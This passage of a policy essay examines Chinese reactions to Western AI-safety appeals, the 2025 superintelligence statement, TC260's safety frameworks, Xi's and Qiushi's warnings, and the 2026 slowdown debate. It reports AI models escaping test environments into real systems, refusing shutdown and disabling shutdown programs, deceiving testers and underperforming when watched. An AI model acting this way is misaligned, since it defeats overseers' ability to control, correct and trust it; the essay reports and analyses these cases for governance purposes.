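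The public's part is less clear. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, reports that the institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. The statement does not specify whether Chinese opinion would count or who would measure it.

At least four prominent people from mainland China signed: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, and found their signatures notable at a time of growing competition between China and the United States. On launch day, RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories. If all four had signed by then, they made up about half of one per cent of the total, though other Chinese scholars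 may be among the rest. Their share has since fallen to almost nothing because members of the public also signed, bringing the total to 134,015 by 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) looked for staff of eight AI companies among the statement's signatories. Six people at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. Of the eight companies' heads, only Zhang Peng had signed.

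Zhang's signature does not oblige Z.ai to change anything. He may also have had less to lose by signing, because a ban that bound everyone would hurt a company behind the frontier less than it would hurt OpenAI. But the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were in a similar position and did not sign. Z.ai had also joined the call for red lines a month earlier, which suggests that the company's position is consistent.

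### Tools for slowing down (July 2026)

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the main open letter of that year, was signed only by employees of frontier AI companies. It said that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to control the results. It asked the American government to back international work on technical means and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

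A week earlier, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu says this triggered the appeal. By 29 July, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The best-known Chinese names on the list belong to researchers in the United States. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Dawn Song both took their first degrees at Tsinghua. Nobody can calculate the exact Chinese share of signatories because many people signed anonymously. A copy of the list from 28 July, posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them without a name.

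Company heads were more willing to sign this text than the ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it from their official accounts. Mark Zuckerberg published his objections the same day, although his chief scientist had signed. He argued that preaching doom and centralising regulation was more dangerous.

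Several mainland scientists signed the London declaration of the IDAIS meetings in 2026 (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*), but IDAIS declarations come from a small invited group. Zeng and Xue also appeared with Senator Sanders in Washington that year. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) called the event a "joint warning", but it was a public meeting with no text to sign.

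### From a priority to a prohibition

| Appeal | Demand | What starts or ends it | Addressee | Means of checking | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Starts at once and lasts at least six months | AI laboratories, then governments | "Verifiable", but no method given; outside audits of the new safety rules | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and others |
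| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Nothing | Nobody named | None | At least seven from mainland organisations |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Agree on red lines between countries | Deadline at the end of 2026 | Governments | "Robust enforcement mechanisms", left to negotiators | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi; four organisations |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit its development | Ends with scientific consensus and strong public support | Nobody named | None | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Peng |
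| Pacing, July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing automated AI research | No slowdown yet | The American government | Part of what the tools would have to provide | Shengjia Zhao and Dawn Song, both in the United States |

Going from the 2023 extinction statement to the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence requires a great deal of further argument. The two are sometimes grouped together as warnings from the same camp, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presents the 2025 text as building on the center's own 2023 statement.

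Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone can still want to build it quickly, for example to get there before a less careful rival. The 2023 statement calls the risk a priority without specifying how to reduce it. Governments respond to pandemics mostly with research, vaccines and monitoring, and a company could likewise offer its own safety research as a contribution. Signatories of the 2025 statement must also believe that such work will not be enough in time, that a ban is a sensible remedy, and that the burden of proof should fall on the builders. Under the 2025 statement, disagreement among scientists is itself the reason to stop development, which the 2023 statement allows to continue.

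Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 statement, but by November 2025 none of their companies' leaders had signed the call for a ban. They may have disliked the remedy, the wording or the politics, so their absence does not show that they had stopped worrying. In July 2026 Amodei signed in favour of being able to slow down, a position between the 2023 statement and a ban.

Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin signed both texts. Zeng's support is unsurprising, but Zhang's is more informative because the warning he signed in April 2026 was about people misusing AI. He appears to have a second worry that he discusses less.

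### The reception of the 2025 statement in China

State media coverage was sparse and rather gentle. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported the statement on the day of its release and named Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon in its first sentence. Mainland readers got the fullest coverage eleven weeks later, in a *People's Daily* interview with Zeng. The interview gave a signatory a large official platform, but both Peng Fei and Zeng softened the demand, so a reader would have learned that serious people were worried but might not have realised that they had asked for a ban.

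Specialists could overlook the appeal too. *AI Safety in China #23* covers that autumn's official speeches, standards, research papers and expert opinion in some detail, but mentions neither the statement nor the call for red lines. This is weak evidence of indifference, since the newsletter mainly follows Chinese policy and research and both appeals came from Western organisers. But it suggests that neither had caused much debate in Chinese policy circles by then.

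The industry's appeal of July 2026 received livelier coverage. Huxiu ran a long article from a popular technology account on WeChat. According to its headline, the employees were demanding that AI "brake" (刹车), but the article explained that they wanted to build a brake without yet using it. It also repeated a suspicion, common among critics of the letter, that leading companies were trying to change the rules through regulation once they had started to fall behind. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) argued that Beijing was unlikely to join such an effort, because Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones and countries in that position seldom agree to slow down.

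### Missing thresholds and missing enforcement

Critics complained that the Statement on Superintelligence was vague and contained no policy a government could adopt. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, an essay defending the statement, reads it as a simple principle that, under present conditions, nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. The essay argues that people need to know that others share this view, and that they can establish this before agreeing on a law. The organisers similarly said they wanted "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

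That is a fair defence of a petition, but it does not solve the practical problem. The organisers also used two definitions of superintelligence. In the statement's introduction, it can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while in the press release it need only outperform them at most such tasks. A company could build a system that met only the looser definition. Neither definition helps a developer who is about to start training, because nobody can be sure how capable a model will be until it exists. A law would have to restrict something that inspectors can observe beforehand, such as the computing power in a training run, or a process such as the unsupervised self-improvement that Xue Lan wants to avoid.

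Stuart Russell, who signed, replied to a different objection, that the demand was too drastic. He said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Aircraft makers face a similar requirement and know how to meet it, but by the signatories' own account nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. Until somebody does, Russell's requirement would have the same effect as a ban.

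The organisers of the red-lines call have gone furthest in answering questions about enforcement. They propose a treaty, national regulators who license and audit advanced systems, and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also point out that companies already use thresholds, such as OpenAI's rule to halt development of a model with critical hacking ability until its safeguards meet a set standard. One possible red line they give is a ban on systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

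None of this binds the signatories. The organisers chose not to endorse specific red lines, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats, and warn that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. Andrew Yao's signature on the call is therefore not evidence that he wants an international inspectorate. The more specific joint statement he signed in autumn 2023 is a better guide to what he wants.

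## The Chinese government's position: keep developing, keep humans in control

The Chinese government shares some of the signatories' fears but has not adopted their demand for a ban on superintelligence. It wants AI to develop quickly and to stay under human control. It also wants all countries to write the rules together through the United Nations, so that a few powerful states cannot write them for everyone else.

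### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping set out this position on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), makes four points. The first is that countries should pursue growth by sharing open-source technology and using AI in every industry. The second is safety, the third is respect for different cultures, and the fourth is fairer global governance, with more help for poorer countries.

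On safety, Xi said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI "is always under human control". He then objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI and put their own security above that of others. He named no country, but he was probably referring to American limits on chip exports to China.

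Near the end, Xi returned to loss of control, arguing that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve "measures to forestall loss of control". He called for better safeguards but did not suggest that progress should slow. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He did not mention superintelligence, extinction or a pause.

Xinhua, the state news agency, gave the warning less prominence than Xi had. Its commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) covers all four points but shortens the second to keeping AI "safe and controllable" (安全可控) and omits loss of control.

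Xi kept to this position at the White House in September, calling for safeguards and human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). That month, his foreign ministry dismissed American executives' proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026).

### Development, security and control

Chinese officials say they give equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重), which leaves open how to trade one off against the other. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the newest version of China's general guidance on AI risks, makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and, in the same sentence, makes preventing risk the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点). An official could quote that sentence to support either a strict rule or a loose one.

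Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, defended this flexibility in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen said that safety measures should match the risks people identify as innovation proceeds, rather than aim for a fixed balance point. The framework recommends "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under supervision with some room for error, and adopts the "agile governance" that Xue Lan favours. TC260 limits this tolerance, saying that the authorities should act promptly where AI endangers national security or human survival.

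"Human control" is ambiguous too. Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao use it to mean that people can stop a machine, but the Communist Party may also mean that the Party can stop AI from upsetting politics. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, argues that the Party worries mainly about its hold on the political process. The commentary accompanies an article of 13 September 2026 by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. Chen warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information systems, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

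Interpreting "human control" as Party control fits China's chatbot rules, in which *anquan* ("safety" or "security") includes the stability of Party rule. It doesn't explain why official texts also discuss models that resist being shut down, a problem for any government. The Chinese government probably wants both political and technical control of AI. When an official asks only for "human control", a listener can't tell which kind he means.

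### The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi spoke of the "important role" of the United Nations. The conference's final document, published by the Chinese news site Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), describes that role as "central" and calls for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) describes the aim as an equal place among the countries that set AI standards.

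The new United Nations bodies cannot limit anyone yet. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026, but its mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027. The second is a scientific panel co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, to keep politics out of the panel's evidence. A government that insists on United Nations rules can therefore develop AI for years before any exist.

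China's preference suits a country that wants to keep developing AI, but that does not make it insincere. Many other governments share its priorities. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and equipment) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

China has also created its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement there a year later. According to the chair's statement, it will be the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. It will be based in Shanghai and open to any country. It aims to help the Global South, broadly developing countries, build, use and govern AI. Its principles include equality and respect for the United Nations Charter and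 national sovereignty.

In the same speech, Xi promised that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, open AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries.

Safety is only a small part of the organisation's stated purpose. Its members are meant to become better at "governance", but the chair's statement does not task the organisation with testing frontier models, collecting accident reports or limiting development. TC260 goes a little further in Framework 3.0, where it wants countries to use the organisation to cooperate on AI safety and align their rules and technical standards.

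Tanner and colleagues think China wants to use WAICO to build "an alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation that follows the United Nations Charter. These descriptions can both be true, since an organisation can respect the Charter and still give its host more influence than it has at the UN.

For extreme risk, WAICO's ability to influence companies at the frontier matters more. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. Other countries could not hold back frontier AI by agreement among themselves. WAICO might one day influence Chinese developers if China chose to submit to its rules, but it has no authority over American ones.

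The chair's statement makes one request of frontier companies, to "advance R&D with prudence" and give their models the necessary guardrails. This is the closest the statement comes to calling for restraint, and it does not bind companies or the governments that attended. Its first point calls innovation the core driving force of AI development.

### The frameworks of 2024 and 2025

Chinese safety guidance had included loss of control almost two years before Xi's speech. TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 9 September 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework's stated purpose was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi had announced the year before. According to China Daily's interview with Wen, the framework dealt mainly with flaws in the technology and risks from its use.

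In one passage, according to The Straits Times' summary, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with people for control. Version 1.0 offered safety advice to developers, service providers and users, but did not oblige them to follow it.

TC260 published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and changed the scenario so that the danger could begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. The system might then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. This resembles an intelligence explosion, although a leap could also have other causes.

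The new scenario strengthens Zeng Yi's case for putting safeguards in place before a sudden leap, which would leave regulators little time to react, but TC260 did not conclude that anyone should stop developing AI.

Version 2.0 also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, told China Daily that the main objective had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. In a commentary on the regulator's website, he wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The commentary appeared more than a year before the Party's theory journal covered the subject of humanity's survival.

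SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the less dramatic, practical content of version 2.0, which includes technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, from development to use. The Carnegie Endowment reads the framework as an account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks of AI. The framework is therefore valuable evidence of expert opinion, but it is not a government decision.

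Chinese experts did not all agree on how urgent the risk was. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

### The guidelines on AI agents

The regulator next turned to AI agents, which are already in use and carry out tasks with little supervision, such as running programs, sending messages or buying things. In spring 2026 a Chinese standards body published a 90-page report on agents. It lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets the report as a move from ad hoc warnings about particular products towards more systematic rules.

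In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other authorities issued guidelines for AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must become better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The risks include poisoned data, manipulated algorithms, system weaknesses and "operational loss of control".

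This last phrase covers failures much more ordinary than the one Zeng fears. An agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a company's files is operationally out of control but threatens nobody's survival. But people would also have to notice and interrupt a failure in a far more dangerous system, so the guidelines may give developers useful practice.

The user's final say is harder to secure. An agent may take hundreds of small steps in an hour, and a person who approves each one soon stops reading them. If the person approves only the overall task, the agent makes many of the important decisions.

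Reuters writes that the guidelines "require" these things of developers but mentions no penalties, and guidelines generally rank below laws and formal regulations in China. Companies still have a strong reason to comply with the regulator that registers their models.

### Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's yearly cybersecurity week. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

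The largest change is that TC260 now treats some loss of control as a present problem. The framework's list of flaws in current models includes taking permissions and resources without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. One box describes industry reports of models that refused to stop when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown program. Other models reportedly detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.

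In another case, a model broke out of its isolated environment and into real outside systems to get a better test score. TC260 does not name the model, but the description closely matches the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The Straits Times reports a similar escape by a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got round the British AI Security Institute's test restrictions in August.

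TC260 concludes only that these cases make it harder to control and interrupt models, and to trust the results of safety tests. This is close to Yao's worry about software without guarantees. The framework puts the more extreme possibility, that AI might escape human control altogether, in a separate class of "derivative" risks, along with effects on society and culture.

In the preface, TC260 also writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency as models learn to optimise and improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control them. This is weaker than Xue Lan's view that AI must not improve itself without engineers, since a developer could be vigilant about self-improvement and still continue it.

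TC260 is similarly cautious about catastrophic risks from AI. It wants China to "study" shared norms for dealing with them, but those norms do not yet exist. Its principle on loss of control repeats Xi's July sentence about laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response almost word for word. Xi had also used the committee's categories of "inherent" and "secondary" risks. The speech and the guidance evidently draw on each other, which is a reason to take the guidance more seriously than its legal status alone would suggest.

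The framework's list of risks also includes a foreign policy concern, that certain countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This would disrupt AI services, but it is very different from a model resisting shutdown. Readers who know only that version 3.0 lists more risks could easily misjudge how much of the list concerns loss of control.

According to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the government is to improve rules, standards and monitoring. Companies are to build safety into a product at every step, from design to withdrawal from service, and industry associations are to share examples and news of incidents. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, outsiders verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

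Much of that system is still missing. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, told CCTV that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to assess the strength of models' guardrails.

Version 3.0 is also "not mandatory", Wen told China Daily, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products. China has no general AI law that would make such advice binding. The 2025 revision of its Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, as *AI Safety in China #23* noted, and in August 2026 the foreign ministry official Sun Xiaobo told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

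### The article in *Qiushi*

The starkest official warning so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi* (求是), the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") first describes familiar cross-border dangers: criminals had forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks had hit water and power systems in several cities, and military algorithms could misjudge a situation and widen a war.

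Qing Yuan then calls it "more alarming" (更令人警惕的是) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that this could even threaten human survival. This is essentially Zeng's argument, published in a journal that sets out the Party leadership's position on matters of doctrine.

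The warning takes up a single sentence. In the next, Qing Yuan says that this danger, like the others, spreads quickly across borders and that no country can handle it alone. The article then turns to inequality. Citing World Bank figures, Qing Yuan says a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of venture capital investment in the field.

The article's second part openly acknowledges that international institutions are weak. Negotiations on a single technical standard can take years, and the United Nations struggles to coordinate the many forums that now discuss AI. When flaws in widely used open-source models became known in 2026, countries had different rules for reporting them, and companies in dozens of countries suffered while officials lacked shared information. Qing Yuan also blames "certain countries" for export controls and for making rules in small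 groups that exclude the Global South.

The recommendations follow from these complaints more than from the threat to survival. Under them, researchers would develop and share tools that trace flaws, detect fakes and assess risks, so that governance keeps up with the technology. Each country would be free to choose how it regulates AI. Governments would leave industry reasonable room to experiment, set red lines for safety, and keep AI under human control. Richer countries would help poorer ones with computing power and training.

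Qing Yuan's article says that innovation and risk control should advance together, which recalls Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law". But it proposes to achieve this by speeding up governance, and never asks developers to slow down. The article does not say what should happen if governance still falls behind, and it identifies no red lines, so a developer could not tell from it which experiments to avoid.

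For international talks, Qing Yuan advises governments to start with easier subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust before attempting harder ones. This is sensible for rivals who distrust each other, but it is poorly suited to the danger described in the first part, because an intelligence explosion might be over before talks reached the harder subjects. Rivals may also have more in common on loss of control than on most subjects, since neither side benefits from an AI that nobody can control.

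The article's authority can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that the article is a policy signal. *Qiushi* belongs to the Central Committee, and its editors would be unlikely to print a claim about human extinction that the leadership found unacceptable. The article builds on Xi's July speech and quotes it at length. Over the previous two years, TC260 had also gone from describing loss of control as a remote possibility to listing reported cases, so the warning is unlikely to be just one writer's opinion.

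On the second reading, it is a journal article that creates no duty, budget or deadline, and its byline gives a name with no post or institution. The sentences on human control come from Xi, but his speech contains nothing like the sentence on human survival. The threat also supports an argument China was already making for multilateral rules and against American export controls.

The first reading is right about what officials may now say. After November 2026, an official or scientist who warns that AI could threaten human survival can cite the Party's journal, which makes the warning safer to repeat. The second reading is right about what the government has decided, because nothing in the article commits the government to restricting any model. A similar sentence in a speech by Xi or a Central Committee decision would be much stronger evidence of a change in policy, and a binding standard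 specifying when developers must stop would be stronger still.

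## The Chinese case against slowing down

Chinese opponents of a slowdown argue that it would preserve the American lead and that poorer countries need the technology. They say American limits on chip sales show the US government's real aims, and they regard closed American models as the greatest present danger. They do not usually claim that AI is safe, but they argue that propaganda and cyberattacks will do serious harm long before any machine escapes human control.

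All these arguments appeared within a few days in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down.

### The reaction in September 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed a worldwide "pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. He also urged the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

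Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by *People's Daily*, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's development. It is not entirely clear whether this was the newspaper's own opinion. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the text as an editorial, which would mean it was. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) describes a commentary that circulated on WeChat. Beijing Daily had already published what appears to be the same text in Chinese on 13 September, as *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026). Either way, the attack came from a Party newspaper and was not a government decision.

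The newspaper acknowledged the danger Amodei fears and used it as an argument against his plan, warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". On 10 September, before the essay appeared, a state news site carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report's opening, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, relays the warning as news and does not treat it as an American plot.

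The most authoritative direct reply came from the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. He rejected the tone of the American debate but did not say whether China would ever accept a slower pace.

The evidence from the commerce ministry is weaker. Stan reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. But ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarizes the same Global Times report, presents the remark as a response to American accusations about distillation. It may therefore have had nothing to do with the essay.

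Most of the other critics spoke only for themselves, although state media chose which of them to quote. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, wrote two widely read columns in his own name.

### Chen Yixin's list of dangers

The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his essay in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration a day after Amodei published his, so he is very unlikely to have written it as a reply. The essay's title, as reported in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), calls for a strong security barrier around AI and for its "healthy and orderly development".

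Chen listed six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site, describes at length:

- Hostile forces can use faked videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which threatens the political system.
- AI makes it faster to find software flaws and turn them into weapons.
- Foreign spies can collect data more easily, and careless Chinese users hand it to foreign AI products.
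- Certain countries use export controls and closed-source systems to hold others back.
- Opaque algorithms and automated decisions disrupt public administration faster than the law can adapt.
- AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Under the second risk, he warns about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, calling them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, as *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes. He also did not discuss China's own offensive hacking.

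None of the six risks Chen lists is loss of control. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes that his essay does not mention human extinction, and concludes that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. This fairly describes Chen's priorities, but his ministry catches spies and protects Party rule, so its list would look much the same whatever the rest of the government feared. TC260's new framework, released the next day, includes models that resist shutdown among its risks.

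Chen also wanted AI to be a strategic industry, with innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline, according to Cowhig's (2026) translation in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen, a minister, lists six dangers and still wants faster development, a good example of the position American readers find hardest to categorize.

### Whether a pause favours the leader

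In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times report, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that a country whose lead is shrinking wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would actually slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

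Li Yuhua made a longer version of the argument in a WeChat article that Huxiu republished as *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* (2026). The title compares the American proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li argues that if China joined a common slowdown, the tests, monitoring of computing power and outside inspections would probably follow American industry standards, and would then limit how far China could catch up. If China refused, Americans would accuse it of shirking its responsibility for global safety.

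Whether a pause favours the leader depends on what it limits. Suppose American models are six months ahead, the upper end of the gap that Hu gives, and every country agrees not to train anything more capable than today's best model. American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could keep working until they caught up, in about six months. The 2023 pause letter called for this kind of limit, set at the level of GPT-4.

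A limit on how fast everyone may improve, by contrast, would keep the follower six months behind for as long as the rule lasted. A pause in training that let companies keep building data centres would also help the United States, which has far more computing power and could pull ahead again when the pause ended.

Amodei's plan is closer to what the critics fear. *AI"踩不踩刹车"，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the nationalist Chinese news site Guancha, reports that he wanted democracies to slow down, at least in the near term, only as far as their lead over China allowed. He also wanted strict verification, so that China could not gain by breaking a promise to slow down. The critics are right that this plan protects the democracies' lead, because it slows them only while they stay ahead and restricts China's access to chips in the meantime. Their objection does not apply to every pause, though they extend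 it that far.

American politicians, by contrast, worry that a slowdown would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead. Qi's experts treat this position as the same policy of containment in different words. But if a slowdown were a good way to hold China back, the politicians most eager to do that ought to support it.

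Li Yuhua's worry about inspections is harder to dismiss, because whoever writes the tests gains influence over everyone who must pass them. But that is a reason for China to help write the tests, and an agreement with real verification would also have to let outsiders check American laboratories.

### Chip controls and the question of motive

The containment argument draws on an aim that Amodei stated openly. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), Hu Xijin called the plan a "cage" for Chinese AI. Some analysts already regard the chip controls as a slowdown that the United States has forced on China alone, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting.

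This is a strong argument against the proposed terms. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why his country should accept a second slowdown while the first remains in place, and what it would get in return. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies.

The argument is weaker when applied to Washington's motives for the appeals, since Amodei runs a company and the president rejected his main proposal. People can and do support chip controls and a slowdown separately. The American government has pursued chip controls without a slowdown, while the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi signed, called for a ban but not for chip controls.

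Some critics prefer a commercial explanation. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, said Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models and wants to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose product might decide the fate of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and the barriers to its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing possible stock market listings at the time. Americans raised the same suspicion, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that companies that believed their models were dangerous could simply slow down on their own.

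These motives are good reasons to check what Anthropic reports about its own models, but they do not show that the models are safe. A company can profit from a true warning. Much of the evidence also comes from sources with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success, including TC260, the Chinese scientists who signed the appeals, and Hugging Face, whose systems an OpenAI model broke into.

Hu and Liu both accept part of this. Liu said people should take long-term risks seriously. Hu describes the danger of uncontrolled AI agents as imminent for the American laboratories, and he believes Amodei sincerely wants to remove it while also holding China back. More fundamentally, Hu argues that AI is still embedded in geopolitics and not the other way round, so China must first ask how Washington would use a slowdown. That is sensible advice for a negotiator, but it gives no reason to expect that a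 system its developers cannot control would harm only one of the two countries.

### Whether closed American models are the main danger

A few American companies hold models that can find software flaws and link them into attacks faster than any human team can. Chinese engineers cannot examine those models to prepare for such attacks. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, adds recent admissions by the companies. On 1 September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Eight days later Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems without permission during security tests.

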